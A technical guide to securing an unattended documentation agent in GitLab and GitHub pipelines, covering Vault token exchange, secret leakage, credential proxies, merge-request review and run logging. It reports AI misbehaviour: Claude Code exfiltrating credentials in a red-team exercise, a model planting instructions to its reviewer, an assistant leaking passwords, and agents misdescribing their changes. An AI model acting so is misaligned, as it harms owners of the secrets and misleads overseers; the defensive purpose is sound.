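The example uses HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets manager. OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault, supports the same kind of login. In GitLab's pipeline file, the job asks for a signed statement:

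```yaml
docs-agent:
  id_tokens:
    VAULT_ID_TOKEN:
      aud: https://vault.example.com
  script:
    - ./start-agent.sh
```

On the other side, an administrator creates a role in Vault that lists the conditions a job must meet. This one adapts an example from GitLab to the documentation agent:

```json
{
  "role_type": "jwt",
  "bound_audiences": "https://vault.example.com",
  "bound_claims": {
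    "ref": "main",
    "ref_type": "branch",
    "ref_protected": "true",
    "project_id": "42"
  },
  "user_claim": "user_email",
  "policies": ["docs-agent"],
  "token_explicit_max_ttl": 60
}
```

GitLab's *OpenID Connect (OIDC) Authentication Using ID Tokens* describes the exchange that follows:

1. GitLab generates the signed statement for the job and puts it in the variable `VAULT_ID_TOKEN`. GitLab calls the statement an "ID token", and its format is a JSON Web Token (JWT).
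2. The runner sends the statement to Vault and names the role it wants.
3. Vault verifies the signature. The job can read its statement but can't change it, because any change would invalidate the signature.
4. Vault compares the statement with the role's conditions. If they match, it attaches the policies named in the role, which determine the secrets the job may read.
5. Vault returns an access token of its own, which in this example expires after 60 seconds at most.
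6. The runner uses that access token to request the secret, and Vault returns it.

The statement gives GitLab's address as the issuer. According to GitLab, its subject field identifies the project and branch by default. For the documentation agent, the subject would be `project_path:example-co/app:ref_type:branch:ref:main`. Other fields hold the project and job numbers.

The branch condition protects the secret from the agent's own merge requests. The agent, or anyone else with the Developer role, could edit the pipeline file on a new branch and add a job that requests the secret from Vault. GitLab would sign a statement that correctly names the branch, and Vault would refuse the request because the branch isn't `main`. But the Vault role above doesn't distinguish between jobs, so any job on `main` that requests a statement for this audience can log in.

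The project condition matters even more. GitLab warns that a role without a project or namespace condition may accept a statement from any job on the same GitLab instance. On GitLab.com, which many companies share, that could include a job from outside the company.

The `aud` field names the statement's audience, the service that should accept it. If the job also logs in to a second service, it should request a second statement with a different audience. Otherwise, whoever runs the second service could use the statement to log in to Vault as the job. According to GitLab's *Tutorial*, Vault 1.17 and later refuse the login if the statement names an audience and the role doesn't. Older guides use variables starting with `CI_JOB_JWT`, which GitLab has deprecated.

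The 60-second limit in the example applies only to Vault's access token. If the job uses that token to fetch a model key that is valid for a year, someone who steals the model key can use it for up to a year.

### How a safely fetched secret leaks again

After the exchange, the job has the secret in plain text. If the job starts the agent with that secret in an environment variable (a named value that programs inherit when they start), the agent can read it with a single command. The signed statement is also in an environment variable, so an agent running directly in the job could repeat the exchange.

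GitHub lists other places where an agent with command-line access can find secrets on a runner, including configuration files, SSH keys, pipeline logs and `/proc`, the folder where Linux shows information about running processes. An agent can read secrets even when nobody is attacking it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

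The same secret is also often stored in several places on a machine. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and collected credentials from machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were pipeline runners, and found 33,185 different secrets. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing a key from one file would often leave several copies.

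The `docker` command for the documentation agent doesn't pass on the job's environment variables, so neither the signed statement nor Vault's response enters the container. The project folder may still contain a credential, because some pipeline tools use an access token to copy the repository and then save that token in `.git/config`. The agent can read this file, though it can't write to it, so the pipeline should delete the token before it starts the container.

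#### When the agent sends the secret out

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude Code sent out AWS credentials in 24 of 25 tries. Every try used the same prompt, so the figure measures how well that prompt worked, not how often Claude gives credentials away. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

Afterwards, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, until someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Any of them could have taken the prompt as an instruction. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

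The theft depended on the credentials being in a file that Claude could read. Anthropic says that credentials that never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker.

#### When the secret leaves in a prompt

An agent can also leak a secret without sending it anywhere unusual. If a command prints a password, the agent's next request to the model includes it, so the model provider and any company that relays the request receive the password.

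The security company Dragos tested how safe prompts are on that route by planting unique links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November 2026, then watching for any use of them. Each secret had gone to only one place, so any use showed that someone had read that prompt. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), intruders had been copying prompts at three companies that run models for others, and none of the three knew.

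In the largest breach, the thief tested some of the planted AWS keys within hours. The thief then searched for stored files and more secrets, and tried to create new accounts to keep access. Some of the stolen prompts carried the "Zero Data Retention" flag, which tells the provider not to store them. The flag didn't protect them because the thief copied requests as they arrived.

OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many hosts, could send its customers' prompts to any of the three providers. The results don't show that the same happens at Anthropic or OpenAI. A company can reduce the risk by sending its requests directly to one provider, but that provider will still receive whatever the agent reads.

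Prompts can also leak long after the run. *An update on our recent security incident*, from Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, describes how an attacker used an exposed access key to copy stored records of agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used them to reach some of Cursor's other tools and copy archived source code and customer support data. On 29 October 2026 the attacker used another stolen credential to plant a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor says the records contained credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

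#### When the agent commits the secret

Together AI, a company that hosts models, told its customers on 21 November that its own coding agent had caused a leak of some of the prompts they had sent in June and July (*Security event*, 2026). Faisal (2026) summarises the notice in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*.

Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. While working on a public GitHub repository, the agent committed a credential that gave access to the private one. Automatic scanning detected the credential and the company reverted the commit, but an outsider had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples.

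The outsider then searched the customers' prompts for more credentials and tested whether they worked. Five of those tested were decoys from Dragos's experiment. Together AI was still checking whether the samples contained any real ones. One committed credential had exposed secrets that other companies' staff or agents had put in their prompts.

Scanning found the credential, but too late, because anyone can read a public commit as soon as it arrives. Scanning the patch before the push would have been better, and an agent without the credential could not have committed it. Together AI has since moved to short-lived or narrowly limited credentials, and to access without stored keys where services support it. It also now checks every merge request for credentials.

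### How often do coding agents leak secrets?

The largest comparison is GitGuardian's, which in 2025 found secrets at a rate of 3.2% in public commits made with Claude Code, against 1.5% in all public commits. GitGuardian describes these rates as the share of commits that contained a secret, but they seem to be secrets per commit, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is 1.5%.

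Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, which matched the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, or to better habits around the tool. GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently, because the yearly average of 32 per 1,000 is higher than the peak month's 31.

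GitGuardian's method also limits what its figures can show about unattended agents. It scans public commits with detectors for known types of key and a machine-learning classifier for passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. It then filters out false matches and excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates. It recognises Claude Code by a `Co-Authored-By` line in the commit message, which means a person made the commit with the tool's help. That person could have noticed the secret or put it there, and GitGuardian stresses that developers remain in control of what they push.

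Commit size may also explain part of the gap. From April, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one, so there were more places where a secret could appear. By the end of the year, the differences in size and leaks had both disappeared.

The August peak is therefore a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The December rate is still too high. At 50 commits a day, 13 secrets per 1,000 commits would mean about one leak every day and a half. An agent that edits a manual and has no access to credentials should leak secrets far less often.

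Some leaks come from the agent program's own files. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "don't ask again", the program saves the command in a settings file. If the command contained a password, so does the file, and the developer may commit it with everything else. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 public repositories, including database passwords and SSH credentials.

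Apiiro's figure is a count, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Another security company, Lakera, scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, according to bdtechtalks in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. In 33 of those, about one in 13, the file contained working credentials. Scanners often miss these because the password is in the middle of a saved command.

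Even though nobody clicks "don't ask again" during an unattended run, the agent can read any credentials in a `.claude/settings.local.json` file that a developer committed earlier. Before the first run, the company should search the repository for this file and cancel any credentials it contains.

### Credential proxies

A credential proxy is a program that runs outside the agent's container. The agent sends it a request without a credential, and the proxy checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it. Anthropic recommends this arrangement because the agent never sees the credential and the proxy can also restrict and log the agent's requests.

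#### For the model key

Claude Code has a setting for the address to which it sends its model requests. For the documentation agent, one more line in the `docker` command is enough to point it at the relay inside the container:

```
  -e ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=http://localhost:8080 \
```

The proxy at the other end of the socket then adds the model key and forwards the request. The company can use an existing proxy for this. Envoy, an established proxy, has a filter that adds credentials, and LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, can add the key and limit the rate of requests.

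GitHub Agentic Workflows has this separation built in. One container holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the provider. Another, the gateway, starts the agent's tools and is the only one that holds their credentials. The agent's own container has neither the key nor the credentials. GitHub also logs the model requests that pass through the proxy and watches for programs in the agent's container that read environment variables, so an attempt to find secrets should leave a trace.

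#### For git

An agent that pushes its own branch needs a proxy that understands git. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one behind Claude Code on the web, a version of the agent that runs in Anthropic's cloud:

1. Inside the sandbox, git logs in to the proxy with a special credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy verifies this credential and inspects the push, including the destination repository and the branch.
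3. If the push goes to the branch configured for the session, the proxy attaches the real access token and sends the push to GitHub.

The branch check adds a limit that GitHub's permissions lack. The real access token may allow pushes to every unprotected branch, but the agent can push only to the branch the proxy accepts. The checks Anthropic describes don't cover file paths, so an agent behind this proxy could still change `src/` on its own branch. The documentation agent doesn't need a git proxy if a separate job pushes for it.

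#### For other services

Most other services expect an encrypted connection, so the proxy can't add a credential unless it decrypts the traffic. Anthropic suggests a custom tool as an alternative. The agent calls the tool with a plain request, such as "fetch this package", and a program outside the container logs in to the service and returns the result. This avoids decryption, but somebody has to write a tool for each service.

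Some programs also ignore the standard proxy settings. Node.js, which runs many JavaScript tools, ignores them by default in its built-in `fetch()` function. From version 24, setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` fixes this. In the documentation agent's container, a program that ignores the settings fails, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose anything.

### What the agent can do with access it can't see

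A proxy hides the credential but still lets the agent use it. If a planted instruction takes over the documentation agent, the agent can't steal the model key, but it can send the model thousands of requests at the company's expense. It can also push harmful content to its own branch through a git proxy. GitHub likewise notes that its agents could flood a project with pointless issues and merge requests without access to any secret.

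The proxy should therefore cap the number of requests per run, as well as restricting the kind of request it accepts.

Even a permissive proxy limits how long and from where someone can misuse the access. An attacker can use a stolen key from another country a month later, but one who controls an agent behind a proxy loses access when the container stops. Claude Cowork sets a similar limit by keeping the user's credentials outside its virtual machine, which receives a narrower access token for one session. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's own.

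Where a proxy isn't practical, a company can often set a service to refuse a credential that arrives from an unexpected network address. Cursor extended such restrictions across its service providers after its breach. These restrictions don't stop an agent from misusing a credential on the runner, but they make a stolen copy much less useful.

### GitLab's set-up script

GitLab's own flows have a weak point before the agent starts. A project can define set-up commands in `.gitlab/duo/agent-config.yml`, under the name `setup_script`, for example to install a documentation builder. GitLab runs these commands outside the sandbox, and GitLab lists the credentials they can read from the environment:

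| Variable | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `GITLAB_OAUTH_TOKEN`, `GITLAB_TOKEN` | an access token that carries the identity of the person who started the flow |
| `DUO_WORKFLOW_GIT_HTTP_PASSWORD` | the password that git uses to contact the repository |
| `DUO_WORKFLOW_SERVICE_TOKEN` | an access token for the service behind the flow |

The commands run with the access of the person who starts the flow, even if somebody else wrote them. Suppose a developer who can see only the manual's project adds a line that sends `GITLAB_TOKEN` to an outside server. When a colleague with access to more projects later asks the agent to fix a page, GitLab runs the line, and the developer receives an access token that carries the colleague's identity.

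GitLab's composite identity limits the damage if the flow has its own service account that belongs to one project. The ready-made flows use an account that belongs to many projects, so the developer could gain much more access.

This attack can happen without a dishonest colleague. If the script installs packages from a public registry, the packages' installation code can run with the same variables present. Shai-Hulud 2 collected credentials during installation. The documentation agent should therefore have no set-up commands. Its container image can include the builder and GitLab's sandbox software.

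GitLab recommends protecting the default branch against direct pushes and requiring approval from trusted maintainers for any change to the configuration file. A line in `CODEOWNERS` names the people responsible:

```
/.gitlab/duo/agent-config.yml  @example-co/security-reviewers
```

This `CODEOWNERS` file should be at the top of the repository, where a new `docs/CODEOWNERS` can't override it. The documentation agent's path check can't replace this rule, because developers' merge requests don't go through that check.

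## Who or what should check a merge request before it is merged?

A merge request raises four questions: whether the patch stays within bounds, whether it contains a secret or a known flaw, whether it is correct, and whether anyone wants it. An approval seems to cover all four, although the reviewer may have considered only one.

| Question | Who can answer it | Example from the documentation agent |
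|---|---|---|
| Is the patch within bounds? | a fixed rule | the patch changes a file outside `docs/` |
| Does it contain a secret or a known flaw? | a scanner, with some help from a second model | an example command includes a working access token |
| Is it correct? | tests and a second model in part, then a person who knows the feature | the page gives the wrong default for the renamed option |
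| Is it wanted? | a person | the option is experimental and the team doesn't want customers to use it yet |

The path check settles the first question, and no text in the patch can change the result. Correctness is harder to check in a manual than in code, because a wrong default value in the program may fail a test, while a page that gives the wrong value still builds without an error. A company can check some of this with fixed rules, for example by running the manual's example commands in a container or comparing the option names on a page with those the program accepts.

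The fourth question is easy to forget because a correct patch looks finished. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected merge requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers evidently also reject work for other reasons, most of which a program can't detect.

### What GitHub checks automatically

Copilot cloud agent runs four checks on its own work and tries to fix any problems they find before it completes the merge request. GitHub doesn't require a separate security licence for these checks, and an administrator can turn each one off.

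- CodeQL, a program that analyses source code, looks for known kinds of security flaw.
- A dependency check looks up each newly added package in GitHub's database of security advisories. It reports malware and any vulnerability rated "high" or "critical".
- Secret scanning looks for keys, access tokens and other credentials.
- Copilot code review, a language model, gives a second opinion on the change.

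Secret scanning is the most useful of these for a manual. CodeQL has little to analyse in a Markdown page, and the dependency check covers only packages the project itself uses, so it would miss a package name in an installation command that readers will copy. The company could cover that gap with a short script that checks package names in changed commands against an approved list.

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a different check between the agent's job and the job that writes to the repository. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a separate job that downloads the agent's requested actions, its patch and the original prompt. A second agent then examines them for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. This agent has no write permission and can only return a verdict. Unless the verdict is "safe", the workflow stops before writing anything to the repository.

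This agent can read the stored files but not the repository. It can detect a suspicious download command, but it can't compare a page with the code it describes, so it works as a security check and provides little evidence of whether the manual is accurate.

The operator can add instructions for the second agent and run ordinary scanners in the same job. For a manual, it would be useful to have the agent report any command that downloads and runs a program, and any link to a site outside the company's own. An example from GitHub runs TruffleHog, a scanner for secrets, with the option `--only-verified`, which reports only credentials that the scanner has confirmed still work. This reduces false alarms but can miss a password for an internal system that the scanner can't reach. Real credentials should never appear in a manual, so the company can leave the option out there.

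### Does a second model make the same mistakes?

By default, GitHub's detection step uses the same AI engine as the agent whose work it examines, so it may miss the same problems the agent missed.

Models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if they are related or more accurate. On one set of questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would produce about 33% if each question had four options. But choosing among given answers is quite different from finding an error in a page, where a reviewer can also fail to notice anything.

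*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers a closer test for documentation. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including ten technical tutorials. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google then reviewed the work in new sessions, without the conversation that had produced it. When Claude reviewed the same work twice, 52% of the errors it found appeared in both reviews. For pairs of different models the overlap was 37% to 46%, so a second model does find somewhat different errors.

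One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper Google model added nothing over Claude's own review. Claude did better than other companies' models on code but worse on the tutorials. The exact figures are uncertain because Song could not verify all of the records of Claude's reviews and excluded one run of doubtful origin. The best pair still missed more than 40% of the errors, so a company shouldn't assume a page is correct because two models found no errors in it.

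A reviewer that is allowed to rewrite code can also damage good code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer that could not run the program then submitted either the same program or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
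|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The last row shows why a reviewer shouldn't be chosen only because it is a different model from the writer. GPT-5.5 was worse than Claude at writing solutions to these problems, and it broke four times as many of Claude's solutions as it repaired. The model reviewing the documentation agent's merge requests should therefore only report problems, citing the line of code that contradicts the page, and let someone else decide on any changes.

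False alarm rates vary widely between models. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models judged matching pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. These miss rates are far lower than Song's, probably because judging one small module is easier than finding every error in a longer piece. Before a company lets a model block merge requests, it should try the model on a few dozen old documentation changes that its writers know to be good.

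Hiding the author's identity from the reviewer also helps. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models that rated patches from 0 to 10 scored their own as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. A new session that contains only the patch and the relevant code avoids the most obvious form of this bias. It doesn't stop the author from planting instructions to the reviewer in the patch, as Mythos 5 tried to do.

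### Who may approve the change

Separation of duties means that the person who makes a change can't also approve it. Coding agents create a loophole in this rule. If a developer asks an agent for a change and the agent counts as the author, the developer can approve the change as though a second person had looked at it.

GitHub doesn't let the person who asked Copilot cloud agent for a merge request approve it. Copilot can't approve or merge the request itself, so a second person has to approve it if the branch requires one approval. The developer who asked for the work can merge it alone if the branch requires none.

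GitLab achieves the same effect by naming the person who started the flow as the author. It argues that asking an AI system to write code is the same as writing it yourself. GitLab designed the rule for companies that must follow SOX, a US law on financial reporting, or security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which typically don't let people approve their own changes for release. The rule works only if the project's settings still bar authors from approving their own merge requests.

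With GitHub Agentic Workflows, an automatic job opens the documentation agent's merge request, so the company has to choose the approvers, for instance through the `docs/` line in `CODEOWNERS`. The developer whose code change started the run didn't ask for the page and probably knows best whether it is accurate, so it makes sense for that developer to check the facts and for a writer to approve the merge request.

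Neither service's rule requires the second person to read anything, and in public projects there is often no second person. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.5% of agents' merged requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of people's. Some agents work through their user's account, so in many of the agents' cases, a developer probably merged what their own agent wrote.

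### What happened to agents' changes in 2025

Most field studies of agents' merge requests use AIDev, a dataset of public GitHub projects. The largest comparison of code quality, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), examined 37,623 merge requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote the other 4,027 in projects that also used agents. Kraishan searched the added code for "security smells", patterns such as a password in the source or an outdated encryption method, and then followed merged changes for 90 days.

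Smells, which are patterns that may indicate a flaw, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' merge requests and 4.6% of those by people. The odds of finding at least one were 37% lower for agents (odds ratio 0.63). Passwords and keys in the code accounted for much of the difference, appearing in 0.9% of agents' merge requests and 2.2% of people's. The search covered only three programming languages, which left 8,933 merge requests.

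The combined figure covers products with very different rates. Codex wrote about 59% of the agents' merge requests in this analysis, and its rate was 2.5%. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, although its merge requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people. Later commits reversed 6.1% of Codex's merged changes, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's.

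Claude Code's merge requests also waited longer for a first review by a person, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. The size of Claude Code's merge requests is a plausible reason. Kraishan had no review records for the human group, so these figures don't show whether agents' merge requests waited longer than people's.

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the same agents' merge requests for security terms, read the 2,598 matches and confirmed 1,293 as security-related.

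| | Share merged | Median time until closed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, security changes | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other changes | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| People, security changes | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |
| People, other changes | 83.5% | 4.41 hours |

Most of the gap between agents' security merge requests and their ordinary ones comes from size, though maintainers also seem to have been wary of the security work. When Siddiq and colleagues compared merge requests with descriptions of similar length, the difference disappeared for short and medium descriptions. Among merge requests with long descriptions, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the others. Perhaps more worrying, the second row of the table shows that half of the agents' ordinary merge requests closed within about seven minutes. That rarely leaves time for a careful review, though some developers may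 have checked the work before the agent proposed it.

A company can't use these results to estimate how often an agent makes security mistakes in late 2026, because the products have since moved to newer models and agents now write a much larger share of all merge requests. The results also don't separate an agent's skill from the tasks that people gave it. If developers gave Codex small, well-defined jobs and Claude Code difficult ones, the difference in reversals and smells could come from the jobs. Large changes are probably still harder to get through review, because that depends on the people reading them.

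### Documentation changes

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) lists documentation among the tasks on which agents have consistently high merge rates. Agents may be good at writing documentation, but a reviewer can also accept a wrong sentence more easily than a program that fails its tests.

*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,997 merge requests labelled as documentation in popular projects, 1,478 by agents and 519 by people. Of the agents' requests, 29.0% changed no documentation file, compared with 16.6% of people's. The study identified documentation files by name and folder, and some of the labels may have been wrong, but a title that begins with "docs" is a poor reason to skip a review. The path check would refuse all the requests that changed no documentation file.

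Yamasaki and colleagues also looked at 119 files that an agent had edited and a person edited next. In 34.5% of them, the person deleted nothing. Where the agent had added more lines than the person deleted, an average of 86.8% of the agent's lines remained. They worry that reviewers examine such changes too little. The figures are consistent with that, but people would also delete little if the documentation was good, and nobody checked whether the surviving sentences were true. A study that checked this would be far more useful for deciding how closely to review documentation.

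Reviewers should also read the patch before the agent's summary. Gong and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes.

### Do reviewers stop paying attention?

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate doesn't carry over to merge requests. A permission prompt covers one action, usually a routine one, and blocks the agent until the user answers, whereas a merge request contains a finished piece of work that the reviewer can leave until the next day. Reviewers may still get into the same habit of approving requests after seeing many harmless ones from the same source.

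Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this habit in merge requests. They compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written merge requests, a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

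Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely. But a comment usually points out a problem, so if the agents improved during 2025, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

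Whether people review agents less than they review each other depends heavily on how one counts. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of agents' merge requests had no recorded review, and that AI systems alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. But in projects that had merge requests from both agents and people, the paper's counts show that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. The kind of participation differed, since about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work in those projects were instructions to an agent.

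More recent data are mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' merge requests, only the developer who had asked for the work examined it, compared with 21.5% for human work. Agents' changes therefore get more or less independent review than people's depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found more code and fewer human review comments per line, with far fewer still for accounts that submit automated work in bulk.

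Anthropic says it cut permission prompts by 84% by using a sandbox that made most actions safe without approval. A company can similarly reduce the number of merge requests people have to review by letting fixed rules reject bad patches first. Yu's team also suggests rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long unbroken runs of approvals.

A more direct test would be to occasionally plant a wrong default value in a documentation draft and count how many reviewers catch it. The reviewers should know that this happens, and a branch rule must keep the planted error out of the manual.

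### Merging low-risk changes automatically

Some researchers would take people out of most merge decisions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that tests, security scans and reviewing agents sign off on each merge request, while people approve only high-risk changes, new designs and code for which someone is legally responsible. A colleague may take days to find time for a review that a program can start at once. The argument is stronger if reviewers' attention is limited, because each trivial patch they read leaves less attention for dangerous ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a small documentation change as an example of what could go through a "fast lane" with automatic checks.

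Few projects let automation authorise merges. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found only 54 merges authorised this way, though it too recommends automatic merging for low-risk, well-tested changes.

The weak point is deciding which changes are low-risk. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* itself warns that a wrong classification could let a dangerous change skip review. Some dangerous changes already skip human review. According to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' merge requests that changed both a program and its deployment set-up were merged without human inspection. Such changes can even edit the pipeline meant to check them.

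The path check keeps the documentation agent away from the pipeline, but a manual can hardly be called "well-tested" when most of its sentences can't be tested for truth. Reviewing models don't make up for the missing tests if they miss errors at a rate close to that in Song's experiment. Automatic merging would also give the agent's text the highest trust level in GitHub's integrity filter, even if no person had read it.

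Automatic merging is reasonable when a fixed rule can verify the whole change. For example, a script can confirm line by line that a patch only replaces `--colour` with `--color` throughout `docs/`. But a script could also have made that change without an agent. A person should still approve any change that needs a model to write it, at least until the company has measured how many errors its reviewers catch and how many of those the automatic checks would have missed.

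### Checklist for a documentation patch

Programs check first, and a failure at any of the first three steps stops the merge request before a person spends time on it.

1. The patch changes only Markdown pages in `docs/`, adds no symbolic links and stays under the limit on files.
2. A scanner finds no credentials in the patch, the title or the description. It does this before the push.
3. The manual builds in a job that has no secrets, and its internal links work. A script lists every new web address and changed command at the top of the merge request.
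4. A model in a new session, preferably a strong one from a different company, compares the changed sentences with the code and reports contradictions. It can't edit the patch.
5. Someone who knows the feature reads the patch before the agent's summary, tries the changed commands in a disposable container and opens the new links.
6. A writer who didn't ask for the change decides whether readers need it, and approves or closes the merge request.

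## How can a bad run be traced, stopped and undone?

Some bad patches will get past reviewers, and some runs do damage before any review. The company then has to find out what the agent did, stop it from doing more and repair what it can. How well it can do this depends mostly on the logs it switched on before the run.

### What to record

A merge request shows the patch and the agent's description of it. To reconstruct a run, the company also needs to know what started it, which instructions the model received and what the agent did with its tools. The table shows where to find this for GitHub Agentic Workflows. Most of the file names come from GitHub's *Artifacts*, which documents the files stored with each run.

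| What to record | What it helps to explain | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and person | why the run happened | the run's page in GitHub Actions |
| Model and settings | whether a new model or setting changed the agent's behaviour | `aw_info.json` |
| Full prompt | which instructions the agent received | `prompt.txt` |
| Tool calls | what the agent read and ran | the logs of the agent and of the gateway that starts its tools |
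| Hosts contacted | where data could have gone | `access.log` |
| Network rules | what the firewall allowed at the time | `policy-manifest.json` |
| Credentials used | which ones to replace | the model proxy's log and the company's audit log |
| Patch and other writes | what the agent proposed or published | the stored patch and `safe-output-items.jsonl` |
| Checks and approver | who or what let the change through | `detection_result.json` and the merge request's page |

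The company needs the prompt for each run, because someone may edit the agent's instructions the next day.

These logs have to be outside the agent's container. The documentation agent's container disappears when the run ends, along with any log inside it, and an agent that can write to a log can also falsify it. The pipeline's ordinary log isn't enough because, as GitHub points out, it captures only what programs print. It misses a network call or background process that prints nothing, but a firewall outside the container still records the network call. GitLab's *Responding to security incidents* recommends sending all logs to an independent, write-only store, which also protects them from someone who takes over the runner.

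Logs of prompts and tool results can contain secrets, as Cursor's breach showed, so only a few people should be able to read them.

### Logs and signed commits on GitHub

GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps a log at each boundary between the agent and its surroundings. It records model requests, attempts to read environment variables, connections at the firewall and tool calls at the gateway. GitHub says it does this because an agent without secrets or write access can still misuse its tools or try to break out.

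The firewall's log is easy to read. GitHub's *Debugging Workflows* gives these two examples:

```
TCP_TUNNEL/200 api.github.com:443
DENIED CONNECT blocked-domain.com:443
```

The firewall allowed the first connection and refused the second. If the documentation agent tries to reach an unfamiliar host, somebody should find out why, even if its merge request looks fine. The log records the host but not what the agent sent there.

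The command `gh aw audit`, followed by a run's number, combines these logs into one report. With two run numbers, it compares the runs and lists new hosts, changes in tool calls and differences in token use, according to GitHub's *Auditing Workflows*. Comparing a bad run with the last good one usually finds the problem faster than reading the whole log. The company should keep the full logs, because the compact `usage` files record each tool call's size and duration but not its content.

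An investigation into a change made by Copilot cloud agent can start from the commit, which lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March that each commit message would also include a permanent link to the session's log. A reviewer who finds an odd change can follow the link to see the agent's reasoning and the tools it used.

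GitHub also signs Copilot's commits. Anyone can enter any author name in an ordinary git commit, so the name "Micah Lee (agent)" on Lee's commits is useful to readers but doesn't prove who made them. A valid signature shows that the commit came from Copilot and that nobody has altered it since.

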